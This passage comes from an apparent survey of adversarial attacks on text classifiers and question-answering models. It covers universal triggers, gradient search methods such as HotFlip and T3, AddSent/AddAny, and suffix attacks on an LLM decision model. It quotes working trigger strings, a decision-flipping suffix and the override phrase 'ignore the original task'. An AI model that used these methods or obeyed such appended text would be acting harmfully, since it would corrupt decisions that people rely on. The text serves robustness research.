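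The recount barely changes the white-box results, and T3 still ranks first everywhere, but the results for the weaker attacks change considerably. On BERT, the success rate of transferred T3 text goes from about twice TextFooler's to about 18 times. TextFooler's success rates on the two models looked similar before the recount, at 0.318 and 0.395, but afterward its rate on SAM is nearly five times its rate on BERT.

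The assumption about wrong labels may not always hold. If BERT first rated a four-star review five stars, an attack pushing the rating down towards one might move it to four. Each such correction hides a successful attack on another review, so the recounted rates are minimums. If a tenth of BERT's wrong labels became right, TextFooler's rate would be 0.072 instead of 0.030, and T3's rate would be about eight times as high as TextFooler's instead of 18 times. The order of the attacks is therefore more reliable than the ratios between their rates. Calculating the exact rates would require the results for individual reviews.

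The targeted rates need less correction, because BERT presumably gave few positive reviews one star, or negative reviews five, before the attack. Wang and colleagues do not report how many. Even without correction, TextFooler's targeted rate of 0.042 shows that it achieved very little against BERT. It is unclear what Wang and colleagues did with three-star reviews, since their rule gives those no target.

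### One trigger for every input

Wallace and colleagues avoid the denominator problem by reporting accuracy before and after the attack, separately for each class. Their universal triggers are short strings that the attacker adds unchanged to every input. They used gradients to search for the triggers on development data and measured the effect on test data.

On movie reviews labeled positive or negative, putting the trigger phrase "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive reviews cut a recurrent network's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Putting "comedy comedy blutarsky" in front of negative reviews cut accuracy on those from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers lowered accuracy more. On positive reviews, accuracy fell to 46% with a one-word trigger and 13% with a ten-word trigger. A second model, which used stronger word representations called ELMo, lost less accuracy. One four-character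 string reduced its accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%, and another reduced its accuracy on negative reviews from 90.1% to 52.2%.

Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *Universal Adversarial Triggers* that accuracy on a set containing only one class is the recall of that class. It doesn't measure the trigger's effect on the other class. If an attacker put "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of every review, the model would probably call nearly all the negative reviews negative. Its overall accuracy on a balanced set would be about 65%, which sounds much milder than the 29.1% on positive reviews alone. Assuming again that wrong labels stay wrong, the success rate on inputs the model first classified correctly is 66% for the positive reviews and 73% for the negative ones.

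Wallace and colleagues barred sentiment words from these triggers. Arockiaraj and colleagues allowed them and found that putting "bad bad bad" in front of positive reviews reduced accuracy from 91% to 38%, without any search. A trigger found by search, "sucks lifeless lifeless", reduced it to 9%. However, a reader might reasonably think a review that opens with either phrase is no longer positive, so it is hard to call the new label an error.

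Wallace and colleagues also attacked models trained on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). They added one word to the start of the second sentence, chosen using the gradients of two models, and also tested it on a held-out third model, which used ELMo. Adding "nobody" lowered accuracy on entailment pairs from about 89% to 0.03% and 0.15% on the first two models, and from 90.88% to 0.50% on the third. Contradiction pairs were much harder to attack. The five best words lowered accuracy on them by an average of 8 to 19 points, depending on the model.

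For one of these models, Wallace and colleagues also report which labels the entailment pairs received. The figures are percentages:

| Added word | Entailment (correct) | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.46 | 8.58 | 1.96 |
| nobody | 0.15 | 0.42 | 99.43 |
| championship | 0.06 | 98.40 | 1.54 |

Adding either "nobody" or "championship" makes the classifier mislabel almost every example, so the two words would score about the same in an untargeted count. When the attacker wants the label "contradiction", "nobody" succeeds 99.43% of the time, while "championship" succeeds slightly less often than adding no word.

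The result for "nobody" is more impressive as a finding about the models than as an attack. The word is part of the sentence being judged and could easily read as a negation, so some people might also choose "contradiction". That objection hardly applies to "championship", and it doesn't apply to "tv", which Wallace and colleagues picked only because it often appears in contradiction pairs in the dataset. Adding "tv" reduced one model's accuracy on entailment pairs to 1.45%, without using gradients.

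### Language models as classifiers

A general language model can classify text if the prompt contains the text and a list of labels. Many commercial services return the answer without probabilities, which makes a word-by-word search difficult. Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, instead ask the model for several guesses, then for its confidence in each, from "Highest" to "Lowest", and turn the replies into a rough probability for each label. The attack replaces up to five words with synonyms and keeps each replacement that lowers the probability of the current label. It edits the original text, so it is not adversarial insertion, but its scoring is unusually clear.

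Formento and colleagues used 500 examples from each of three datasets: movie reviews (SST-2), news topics (AG-News) and yes-or-no questions that need some reasoning (StrategyQA). They attacked only the examples that the model got right. Accuracy under attack is calculated over all examples, while the success rate is calculated over only those they attacked. The last column below is 100 minus accuracy under attack, which is how Wang and colleagues would have counted success.

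| Model and dataset | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Success over correct inputs (%) | Success over all inputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, SST-2 | 90.6 | 72.7 | 19.7 | 27.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, AG-News | 61.6 | 43.1 | 30.7 | 56.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, StrategyQA | 60.2 | 32.7 | 45.7 | 67.3 |
| Mistral-7B, SST-2 | 87.9 | 71.8 | 17.9 | 28.2 |
| Mistral-7B, AG-News | 66.0 | 40.8 | 38.3 | 59.2 |
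| Mistral-7B, StrategyQA | 59.9 | 36.2 | 39.3 | 63.8 |

On AG-News, counting all inputs would nearly double the success rate against Llama. The StrategyQA results call for caution under either count, because a model that gets 60% of yes-or-no questions right is not far above guessing. Some of its correct answers were probably lucky, and those may be easy to change.

The best earlier attack that used only final answers succeeded on 9.7%, 26.7% and 29.7% of the examples Llama had classified correctly, so the stated confidence clearly helped. The evidence is weaker for Mistral on SST-2, where another earlier method reached 16.1%, compared with 17.9% for the attack that used stated confidence. That is a difference of about eight reviews out of roughly 440 classified correctly. Some of the synonyms are also unconvincing. In one example, "a refreshingly serious look" becomes "a blithely serious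 heed", and the label changes from positive to negative. The change passed an automatic similarity check, but a careful reader might doubt that the two phrases mean the same thing.

Both models are small and date from 2024. A newer kind of system, the typed decision model, gives the attacker more information. It takes a question and a document and returns a probability for each allowed answer, without writing any text. In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) attacked Jev, a commercial typed decision model from TypeSafe. Their attacker reads the probabilities and can add up to 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of the document, but cannot change the question.

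Liu and colleagues count success more strictly than any of the studies above. On nine public text datasets, they attacked only documents whose correct answer was "yes" and for which Jev gave "yes" a probability of at least 0.8. An attack succeeds if it changes the answer to "no". Jev's probabilities vary slightly when the same request is repeated, so a single query could return "no" by chance. They repeated the queries before accepting a success to guard against this.

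A separate search for each document, with up to 2,000 queries, succeeded on 58 of 180 documents, or 32%. For 50 of those 58, the answer also changed in at least six of ten fresh queries. A search of this length took about two minutes for an email and cost around ten cents. Liu and colleagues then used ten training documents to look for one suffix per dataset, and tried it on documents not used in the search. These suffixes changed 114 of 264 answers, or 43%. With no suffix, or with a harmless note, none of the 264 answers changed.

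The rates behind the average range from 10% on news articles and on abstracts of scientific papers to 67% on patents. One suffix, "is 'no' accurate for category of question below", changed 63% of the answers about encyclopedia entries. Another, found on full scientific papers, changed 90–100% of the answers on five other datasets with different questions. But the weakness depends on the form of the question. When Jev had to choose between the named options "yes" and "no" instead of judging whether a statement was true, the suffixes changed none of the 150 answers on the five datasets whose suffixes kept the form "is 'no' accurate" or a close variant.

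The strict choice of documents removes ordinary errors, so the baseline for the 43% is zero. It also removes the correct answers that Jev was unsure about, which are probably easier to change, so the rate over all correct answers may well be higher. Like the trigger results, the 43% figure covers only one class and cannot be converted into overall accuracy or macro F1.

Liu and colleagues kept the correct answer the same by banning words related to the question from the suffix. For example, if the question was whether an article is about sport, the suffix could not contain "team" or "league". Banning words cannot keep a review's sentiment the same, so they left movie reviews out of all their totals, although a single suffix changed 13 of 30 answers about them.

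*DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a different October 2026 study of Jev, shows how much the counting rule can matter. Lan and colleagues made several altered versions of each input and report two success rates. The first counts an input as a success if any version works, and the second counts every version separately. If one of four versions works, the input scores 100% by the first method and 25% by the second. By the first method, edits to the text succeeded on 69.7% of Jev's correct decisions. The rate fell to 36.6% when two other language models had to still find the original answer in the successful version.

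The two studies report very different results for plain instructions such as "ignore the original task". Liu and colleagues found that common instructions of this kind changed none of Jev's correct answers in 10,240 paired tests on emails, and none on their other datasets. Lan and colleagues found that at least one of four such instructions, added to the content, changed 46.3% of Jev's correct decisions and produced the attacker's chosen answer in 41.9%. Counting the best of four attempts explains only part of the gap, because the most direct instruction alone changed 22.2%. Lan and colleagues also included decisions that Jev was unsure about, choices among many options, and numerical scores, where a shift of more than half a point from the reference counts as an error. Neither study shows how much each of these differences contributes to the gap.

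## White-box attacks that use gradients

The search for a suffix against Jev could take 2,000 queries for one document, because each query showed the effect of only one candidate text. An attacker who has the model's parameters learns more from each run. The loss is a number that falls as the output gets closer to what the attacker wants. After the model processes a passage, one backward pass through the network gives the gradient of the loss, which shows how the loss would change if each input number moved slightly.

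An attacker, however, cannot make arbitrarily small changes to words, because the altered text must still consist of words from the model's vocabulary. The model looks up each word's embedding, a fixed list of numbers, and the gradient applies to that list. Shifting the embedding of "Denver" a little in the right direction gives a list that belongs to no word, and the nearest real word is probably still "Denver".

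To get around this, the universal trigger search uses the gradient to estimate which whole word to swap in. T3 instead searches among numerical encodings of sentences, where small steps are possible, and then turns the result back into text.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

The trigger search builds on a shortcut from Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, who attacked a news classifier that reads text letter by letter. They used the gradient to estimate what a full jump from one symbol to another would do. For words, let e be the embedding of the current word, e′ the embedding of a candidate replacement, and g the gradient of the loss L at e. Then

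L(e′) ≈ L(e) + (e′ − e)·g

This first-order approximation treats the loss as changing at a constant rate from e to e′. L(e) and e·g are the same for every candidate, so an attacker who wants a low loss only has to find the word with the smallest e′·g.

Suppose that embeddings have just two numbers, the current word is "the" with e = (0.2, 0.1), the loss is 3.0, and g = (−1.0, 0.5). The true losses in the last column of this invented example come from running the model on each candidate:

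| Candidate | Embedding | Estimated loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| about | (0.9, −0.5) | 2.00 | 2.6 |
| since | (1.2, 0.3) | 2.10 | 2.4 |
| river | (−0.4, 0.6) | 3.85 | 3.5 |

The estimate correctly rules out "river", but it ranks "about" above "since", even though "since" is the better choice. Such mistakes are common because the formula is accurate only for tiny moves, and swapping one word for another is a larger move. *ADAPT* (2026), which describes a later method of this kind, calls it an "operative assumption" that the gradient predicts the effect of a swap. The usual precaution is to use the estimate only to make a shortlist, then test each word on it by running the model.

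The estimate still saves much computation. With eight words to choose and a vocabulary of 50,000, testing every single-word replacement would take 400,000 runs of the model. The estimate needs one forward and one backward pass, followed by simple arithmetic for each word.

Swapping one character is rarely enough to fool the classifier, and the best single swap may not be part of the best pair. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore used beam search, which keeps several partly altered texts at each step, while greedy search keeps only the best one. With ten texts in the beam, they fooled the classifier on more than 90% of articles, even when they counted only wrong labels given with at least 0.9 confidence. Greedy search did worse, especially when only high-confidence errors counted. In one article, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the label from world news, with 57% confidence, to science and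 technology, with 95% confidence.

Ebrahimi and colleagues used this estimate to edit the original text, but it also works for inserted words. *CamoDocs* (2026) applies it to documents that an attacker plants for a language model to retrieve.

### Universal triggers on SQuAD

Wallace and colleagues built triggers for SQuAD as well as for classifiers. A SQuAD trigger is a string of about ten words added before the paragraph, and it contains the answer the attacker wants the model to give. They made one trigger for each of four question types (why, who, when and where) and used it on every question of that type. The target answer for "when" questions was "january 2014".

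Let t be the trigger, *p* a passage, *q* a question of the chosen type, and ỹ the target answer's position inside the trigger. The search looks for

t* = argmin over t of E[ L(ỹ, f(t; p, q)) ]

where "t; p" means the trigger followed by the passage, and E is the average over passages and questions. The loss adds up how improbable the model finds the two ends of the target answer:

L = −log P(start = "january") − log P(end = "2014")

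Here "january" and "2014" stand for the positions of those words in the trigger. The loss is close to zero when the model gives both positions a probability close to 1. Because the loss is averaged over paragraphs, a word that helps on one paragraph but hurts on most others is not kept.

The search runs as follows:

1. Fix the target answer and fill every other position in the trigger with "the".
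2. Put the trigger in front of a batch of passages, run the model, and average the gradient over the batch at each trigger word.
3. For each position *i* outside the target answer, rank the whole vocabulary V by the update rule below, and shortlist the best 20 words.
4. Work through the positions from left to right. Combine the five best triggers so far with the 20 shortlisted words, run the model on all 100 combinations, and keep the five with the lowest true loss.
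5. Take a new batch and repeat until the trigger stops improving.

The update rule in the third step is the first-order estimate again:

eᵢ ← argmin over e′ in V of (e′ − eᵢ)·∇L(eᵢ)

where ∇L(eᵢ) is the averaged gradient at position *i*. Beam search made little difference when Wallace and colleagues attacked classifiers, but it helped substantially on SQuAD. They also tried taking a small step in the embedding space and moving to the nearest word, which worked more slowly. Starting again from different random words led to triggers with similar losses, so a model has several triggers that work about equally well.

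For "when" questions, the search returned "; its time about january 2014 when may did british". Wallace and colleagues ran the search on 2,000 questions held out from the training data. They tested the triggers on SQuAD's development set, again counting only exact matches with the target.

| Question type | Questions | Clean exact match (%) | Success, target answer alone (%) | Success, full trigger (%) |
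|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 155 | 32.3 | 0.6 | 31.6 |
| Who | 1,109 | 72.5 | 13.8 | 48.3 |
| When | 713 | 80.6 | 28.6 | 44.0 |
| Where | 478 | 60.0 | 16.9 | 46.7 |

Over all 2,455 questions, the success rate comes to 45.7%. (The 72% for "why" questions in the abstract of the paper matches a shortened trigger on a different model.)

The column for the target answer alone is the baseline. For "when" questions, writing "january 2014" in front of the paragraph, with no search, made BiDAF give that date 28.6% of the time, and the eight words around it added 15.4 points. For the other three types, the surrounding words added between 30 and 35 points, so most of the attack's success there came from the search.

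Wallace and colleagues tested whether an attacker could pick those words without gradients. They drew words at random from those that most often appear next to answers of each type, such as "because" for "why" questions. They made 20 triggers per type and reported the one that did best on average across five models. On BiDAF, it reached 29.1% for "when" questions, barely better than the date alone, and 0.0% for "why" questions.

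The words around the answer in a trigger matter more than the answer itself. Changing only "january 2014" to "april 2015" in the trigger gave a success rate of 45.3%, and changing "new york" to "los angeles" gave 49.2%. An attacker could therefore run the search once and fill in new answers later.

Word order and position also affect how well at least some triggers work. Wallace and colleagues built a second set of triggers using two copies of BiDAF. The new "when" trigger succeeded on 39.4% of questions. When its surrounding words were shuffled ten times at random, the success rate averaged 21.2%, though the best shuffle reached 38.0%. Moving the trigger from the front of the paragraph to the end cut its success rate to 13.9%, but the same move raised the "why" trigger's rate from 31.6% to 37.4%.

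These rates only loosely limit exact match against the true answer. If 44.0% of answers to "when" questions are "january 2014", and that date is never correct, at most 56.0% can be right, so exact match must have fallen by at least 24.6 points. For "why" questions, BiDAF's clean exact match was only 32.3%, so the trigger's 31.6% rate could have come entirely from questions that BiDAF was already getting wrong, without lowering exact match.

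### T3 writes a sentence for each question

A trigger has to work on every paragraph, so it cannot contain anything specific to one question. T3 produces a new sentence for each question and can reuse the question's words. Wang and colleagues start by turning the question into a statement with a false answer. A program splits the question into its verb and the phrases that go with it, then replaces the question word with the false answer. "Who ended the series in 1989?" becomes "Donald Trump ended the series in 1989".

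The next step converts this starting sentence, or seed, into numbers that can change gradually. T3 uses an autoencoder, in which an encoder network turns a sentence into a list of numbers and a decoder network, trained together with the encoder, rebuilds the sentence from the list. The autoencoder follows the sentence's dependency tree, a diagram of which word depends on which. In the example, "ended" is the root, and "Trump" and "series" depend directly on it. The encoder works up from the outermost words to the root, and the decoder works down from the root, producing a word at each point of the tree. Wang and colleagues trained the autoencoder on 500,000 Yelp reviews to reproduce its input.

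Call the encoding of the seed z. T3 looks for a change δ that makes

‖δ‖ + c·f(z + δ)

as small as possible. The first term is the size of the change, so it keeps the encoding close to the seed. The second is the attack loss, and the constant *c* sets the balance between them. Let t₁ and t₂ be the positions where the attacker wants the model's answer to start and end. The attack loss is

f(z + δ) = max(ℓ₁ − Z₁(t₁), −κ) + max(ℓ₂ − Z₂(t₂), −κ)

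To compute it, T3 decodes z + δ into a sentence, appends the sentence to the passage and runs the target model. Z₁(t₁) is the model's raw score for starting the answer at t₁, and ℓ₁ is the highest start score at any other position. Z₂(t₂) and ℓ₂ are the corresponding scores for the end of the answer. In BERT, these scores are the dot products S·Tᵢ and E·Tᵢ.

Each difference is the highest score among the other positions minus the target position's score. Suppose κ is 1. If the best other start scores 7 and the target start scores 5, the first term is 2. If the best other end scores 6 and the target end scores 8, the difference is −2, which the formula cuts off at −1. The total is 1. The second term can't fall any further, so the gradient now comes only from the start term. This is useful because a model that has moved only the end of its answer would return an overly long span, as BiDAF sometimes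 did under AddSent. Once both terms are negative, the target has the highest start and end scores, so the model returns it. κ sets the margin that the search aims for in each score.

Wang and colleagues minimise the total by gradient descent, with up to 100 steps, and choose *c* and κ by binary search. For this, the gradient has to pass back through the decoder, which normally outputs the highest-scoring word at each point. That choice jumps from one word to another and so has no useful gradient. During the search, T3 replaces it with a weighted mixture of words:

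weights = softmax(word scores / τ)

As the temperature τ falls, the mixture gets closer to a single word. After the search, the decoder goes back to picking one word at each position. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) uses a related technique without an autoencoder. Its attack, GBDA, uses gradient descent to adjust a probability for each possible word.

In an answer-targeted attack, T3 copies the chosen answer into the sentence unchanged and lets the decoder rewrite only the words around it. In a position-targeted attack, the decoder may rewrite the answer as well. To create the false answer in the seed for this second attack, T3 finds the phrase in the passage that contains the model's original answer and replaces that answer with words whose embeddings are close to it.

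T3 can also change the encoding at the word level or the sentence level. The word-level version changes the numbers for each word separately. In one example it turned "I had an emergency situation" into "I had an appalled situation". The sentence-level version changes only the numbers at the root, and the decoder rebuilds the whole sentence from them. It turned the seed about the BBC series into "Donald Trump ends a program on 1988". The word-level version has more numbers to adjust and can produce garbled sentences such as "We are non-consecutive defined by sammi proof system".

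T3 accepts a sentence only if it shares no words with the sentence that contains the correct answer. Otherwise, it keeps searching. The check presumably ignores small words, since "a" appears in both the BBC sentence and the inserted one. If no sentence passes within the allowed steps, the attack on that question counts as a failure.

### White-box scores on BERT and BiDAF

Wang and colleagues used the same 1,000 SQuAD questions as Jia and Liang and ran AddSent on the same two models for comparison:

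| Inserted text | BERT, exact match | BERT, F1 | BiDAF, exact match | BiDAF, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2 | 88.6 | 60.0 | 70.6 |
| T3, word-level, position-targeted | 29.3 | 33.2 | 15.0 | 17.6 |
| T3, word-level, answer-targeted | 43.2 | 47.3 | 21.0 | 23.6 |
| T3, sentence-level, position-targeted | 49.1 | – | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| AddSent (black-box) | 46.8 | 52.6 | 25.3 | 32.0 |

The word-level attack with a fixed position does by far the most damage. Fixing the answer weakens the attack by about 14 points of F1 on BERT and 6 on BiDAF.

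The last two rows are more surprising. The sentence-level attack has full access to the model's gradients, yet on both models it lowered exact match less than AddSent, which uses only the model's final answers. Gradients evidently help a lot only when the attack is also allowed to produce awkward text.

Wang and colleagues note that BERT lost 55.4 points of F1 and BiDAF lost 53.0, and take this as a sign that BERT is insecure. But BERT started from a higher clean F1 and kept 37% of it, while BiDAF kept 25% of its own.

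They also compared T3 with universal triggers on targeted exact match:

| Attack | BERT, targeted exact match (%) | BiDAF, targeted exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|
| T3, word-level | 43.4 | 71.2 |
| T3, sentence-level | 32.1 | 53.3 |
| Universal triggers | 1.4 | 21.2 |

T3 is clearly better than a trigger at forcing a chosen answer, but the attacker must know the question in advance and run a new search for each one. Someone who plants a trigger in a web page needs to know only what type of question to expect, and no longer needs the model once they have the trigger.

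The 21.2% for triggers on BiDAF is also less than half the 45.7% that follows from Wallace and colleagues' own results. The mix of questions may explain part of the difference. Many SQuAD questions begin with "what" or "how". Wallace and colleagues made no trigger for these, and "donald trump" is an unlikely answer to most of them. T3 can partly overcome this because its sentence repeats much of the question.

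Triggers can still harm BERT despite a targeted score of 1.4%. Chen and Durrett (2020) tried the published triggers on a BERT model in *Robust Question Answering Through Sub-part Alignment*, and the model's F1 fell by 8.3 to 16.8 points, depending on the question type.

### How much the score depends on the search

Wang and colleagues repeated the position-targeted attack with different starting sentences, or seeds, for BERT and a different autoencoder for BiDAF. The random seed was any sentence except the one containing the answer, with a false answer added at the end. The answer-based seed was the sentence containing the model's original answer, with that answer replaced by similar words. The plain autoencoder used for BiDAF read and wrote sentences word by word, without a tree.

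| Model and attack | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, no attack | 81.2 | 88.6 |
| BERT, random seed | 67.9 | 74.4 |
| BERT, answer-based seed | 50.6 | 55.2 |
| BERT, question-based seed | 29.3 | 33.2 |
| BiDAF, no attack | 60.0 | 70.6 |
| BiDAF, plain autoencoder | 51.3 | 57.5 |
| BiDAF, tree autoencoder, sentence-level | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| BiDAF, tree autoencoder, word-level | 15.0 | 17.6 |

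Wang and colleagues attacked the same BERT model in all three white-box runs, with the same access and the same maximum number of steps. The attack lowered F1 by 14.2 points with random seeds and by 55.4 points with question-based seeds. AddSent, which doesn't use gradients, reduced BERT's F1 to 52.6, lower than two of the three white-box runs did.

Gradient descent improves its starting sentence in small steps, so after a poor start it can run out of steps far from the best sentence. A random sentence has little in common with the question, so the search has to create the resemblance. The answer-based seed starts as a near-copy of a sentence that the finished text is not allowed to share any words with, so the search may spend many of its steps replacing words that would have helped. More steps might reduce the effect of a poor start. *TextGrad* (2022), a gradient attack on classifiers,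 succeeded more often as its number of steps increased.

The plain autoencoder probably failed because it was worse than the tree version at rebuilding sentences, with an average reconstruction loss of 1.43 against 0.63. An attack can find a promising encoding and still lose the benefit when the decoder turns it into text.

It follows that a white-box score limits a model's worst case from one side only. Suppose that W is the lowest average F1 that any choice of valid inserted sentences could produce. Then

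W ≤ F1 under any particular attack that uses valid sentences

For BERT, W is at most 33.2 if the attacked examples are valid, and it could be much lower. The random-seed run alone would have given only an upper bound of 74.4. Checking every sentence is infeasible because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-word strings.

Guaranteeing a minimum score requires a proof that covers all the allowed inputs. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) computed such a guarantee for networks with one hidden layer, against attacks that change each input number by a limited amount. BERT-base has twelve layers, and inserting a sentence is a much less restricted change. Wang and colleagues mention interval bound propagation as a way to extend guarantees to text, but leave it for future work.

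Without a proof of robustness, combining attacks gives a tighter upper limit on a model's worst-case score. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends running several attacks and keeping the most damaging result for each input, as AddSent does with its pool of sentences. The combined score can't be higher than the score under the strongest single attack, and it is often lower. If one attack fools the model only on the first of two questions and another only on the second, each leaves an average F1 of 0.5, but together they leave 0. Wang and colleagues report a separate average for each of three starting sentences. Taking the lowest score for each question across those three attacks and AddSent would give BERT an F1 of 33.2 or less, without any new search.

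*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) shows that gradient attacks with full access to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, usually fail even when a solution is known to exist. To build each test, the researchers tried huge numbers of short texts by brute force until they found one that made GPT-2 produce a particular rare word. They then ran existing attacks to see whether they could find any text of the same length that did so. GBDA passed 3.1% of the tests, and ARCA, a later relative of HotFlip and the trigger search, passed 11.1%. Allowing ten times as many tokens raised these rates to only 9.5% and 30.6%, respectively. Forcing a language model to write a rare word is harder than misleading BiDAF, so these rates do not carry over to SQuAD.

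Search methods have improved since then, partly through changes other than better use of gradients. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) compared 14 methods on four language models with the same computing budget, and HotFlip came last. One of the better methods used random numbers instead of the gradient to choose which words to test, and it did about as well as a standard gradient attack.

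## Black-box attacks that query the target or need no access

Most of AddSent's effect comes from how it writes the inserted sentence, which requires no access to the model. An attacker can do further damage by testing texts on the target model, and the amount depends on what the model returns and how often the attacker can query it.

### Writing a sentence without the model

Jia and Liang use the same four steps to write sentences for AddOneSent and AddSent. Their running example is the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

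1. **Change the meaning of the question.** The program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a database of word meanings. It replaces names and numbers with the nearest word of the same part of speech in GloVe, a published set of word embeddings. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". If no word changes, the program gives up and returns the original passage.
2. **Pick a fake answer.** The program assigns the correct answer to one of 26 types, each with a single fake answer that Jia and Liang chose in advance. In this example it recognises the correct answer only as a proper noun, and the fake answer for that type is "Central Park".
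3. **Turn the question into a statement.** About 50 hand-written rules do this. The rule for this question produces "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. **Repair and check the sentence.** Five crowdworkers each correct the grammar, which gives up to five versions. Three others throw out versions that are still ungrammatical or that contradict the correct answer.

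AddOneSent then picks an approved sentence at random, while AddSent picks the most damaging one.

In 100 cases where the BiDAF ensemble failed, Jia and Liang found a changed name in 75 of the inserted sentences, an antonym in 33 and a changed number or date in 17. Some sentences had more than one change. The crowdworkers occasionally departed from the usual pattern. For example, one question asked how Kenya curbs corruption, and the model answered "corruption" after the sentence "Tanzania is curbing corruption" was inserted.

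AddOneSent needs neither the model nor its training data, but it is labor-intensive because eight people work on every sentence. It also needs the correct answer, which determines the type of the fake answer.

The human repairs seem to have little effect on how far AddSent lowers F1. Nizar and Kobren ran AddSent without the repairs, which are its fourth step, and the F1 of a BERT model fell from 89.9 to 53.2. Wang and colleagues used the human-edited sentences on another copy of BERT and got an F1 of 52.6. The crowdworkers still help keep the attacked examples valid.

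### Which part of the sentence does the damage

In *Are Multilingual BERT models robust?*, Rosenthal, Bornea and Sil (2021) automated the whole procedure. They reduced the rules to eight, one for each common question word and one for everything else, and inserted the sentence at a random position in the passage. Their program doesn't need the correct answer, because it runs the model once on the original passage and picks a fake answer of the same type as the model's own. The attack therefore needs only one query.

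They wrote four versions of each sentence. A version either has a fake answer or leaves the answer out, and it either changes one name or other word from the question or keeps them all. These are the F1 scores on SQuAD for BERT and for multilingual BERT, a version trained on text in many languages:

| Inserted sentence | BERT | Multilingual BERT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0 | 89.0 |
| Fake answer, question changed | 47.8 | 38.3 |
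| No answer, question changed | 76.9 | 62.5 |
| Fake answer, question unchanged | 39.3 | 13.0 |
| No answer, question unchanged | 87.2 | 67.8 |

The first kind of sentence, which Rosenthal and colleagues call RARQ (random answer, random question), is the closest to AddSent. It lowered BERT's score by 38.2 points. The same kind of sentence without a fake answer lowered it by only 9.1, so a sentence has to offer a fake answer as well as resemble the question to mislead BERT.

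Scores fall most when an added sentence gives a fake answer to the unchanged question, but these drops are the hardest to interpret because the passage then contains two conflicting answers, with no obvious reason to prefer the original. Jia and Liang would reject such a sentence because it contradicts the correct answer.

Multilingual BERT had the higher clean score and lost more under every version. Rosenthal and colleagues also tested it on MLQA, a dataset with the same questions in seven languages, where the question and the passage can be in different languages. A RARQ sentence in the language of the passage lowered the average F1 over all language pairs from 52.1 to 36.3. A RARQ sentence in the language of the question lowered it to 15.7, and the attacker needs only a translation program to do this.

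### AddAny's search over ten words

AddAny searches for the ten words that give the lowest expected F1, starting from a random string. It visits the ten positions in random order and at each position tries every word of the question and 20 words from a list of the 1,000 most frequent in the Brown corpus, a standard collection of English texts. If three passes over all ten positions have not fooled the model, AddAny starts four more random strings and works on all five for another three passes.

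A SQuAD question has about 11 words, so each position takes about 31 queries and each pass about 310. Three passes with one string take 930 queries, and three more with five strings take 4,650. If none of the six passes succeeds, the attack uses about 5,600 queries on that question, over a thousand times as many as AddSent uses.

In an example from Nizar and Kobren, BERT correctly answered "Wojciech Bogusławski Theatre" when asked which theatre was the best example of "Polish monumental theatre". After the attack added the words "theatre best monumental example was example theatre example land main", BERT answered "land main", the only two added words that do not come from the question.

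To test how much the attack depends on the question's words, Jia and Liang also ran AddCommon, the same search with only the common words as candidates.

### What more access adds

This table compares F1 under the four attacks. The first four rows come from Jia and Liang and the last from Nizar and Kobren, who skipped the human repairs and did not run AddCommon:

| Model | Clean | AddOneSent | AddSent | AddCommon | AddAny |
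|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match-LSTM, single | 71.4 | 39.0 | 27.3 | 38.9 | 7.6 |
| Match-LSTM, ensemble | 75.4 | 41.8 | 29.4 | 51.0 | 11.7 |
| BiDAF, single | 75.5 | 45.7 | 34.3 | 41.7 | 4.8 |
| BiDAF, ensemble | 80.0 | 46.9 | 34.2 | 52.6 | 2.7 |
| BERT-base | 89.9 | 56.5 | 53.2 | – | 5.9 |

For the single BiDAF model, AddOneSent takes away 29.8 points and AddSent another 11.4. AddAny takes a further 29.5 and leaves almost nothing.

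AddAny has extra access to the model, and it also drops the requirement that the text be grammatical. It can string together any ten words, which gives it far more options than an attack that has to write a sentence about Central Park. Because the two changes come together, we cannot tell how much of the fall from 34.3 to 4.8 is due to each.

AddCommon has the same access as AddAny and the same freedom from grammar, but it cannot draw on the question's words. BiDAF keeps an F1 of 41.7 under AddCommon, so the question's words account for about 37 points of AddAny's effect. Although AddCommon uses output probabilities and thousands of queries, it does less damage than AddSent, which uses five queries and sees only final answers. On both ensembles, AddCommon is weaker even than AddOneSent, which makes no queries.

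So neither access to the model's probabilities nor freedom from grammar is enough to bring F1 close to zero. Words from the question are not enough either, since AddSent's sentences are full of them. AddAny has all three. The missing experiment is a search with AddAny's access and budget, but restricted to grammatical sentences, which would show how much of the last 29.5 points comes from access alone.

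AddAny lowered average F1 over the four models in the first four rows from 75.7 to 6.7, while AddSent lowered it to 31.3 and AddCommon to 46.1. Jia and Liang also ran AddSent on twelve other published models, which they had not used while developing the attacks. Over all sixteen models, AddSent lowered average F1 from 75.4 to 36.4. AddOneSent lowered it to 46.6, so it achieved about three quarters of AddSent's effect without any access to the model.

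They did not run AddAny on the other twelve because some of those models did not return probabilities. An outsider would have the same problem with any service that returns only an answer. The averages of 36.4 and 6.7 therefore come from different sets of models as well as different attacks.

### TASA: rewording the answer sentence

AddSent and AddAny don't change the original passage, so they leave the evidence for the right answer intact. Cao, Li and colleagues (2022) also weaken that evidence with the Twin Answer Sentences Attack (*TASA*). They argue that question answering models rely mostly on words that the question and the passage share. Their attack rewords the sentence that contains the answer so that it shares fewer words with the question, then adds a distracting sentence that keeps those words.

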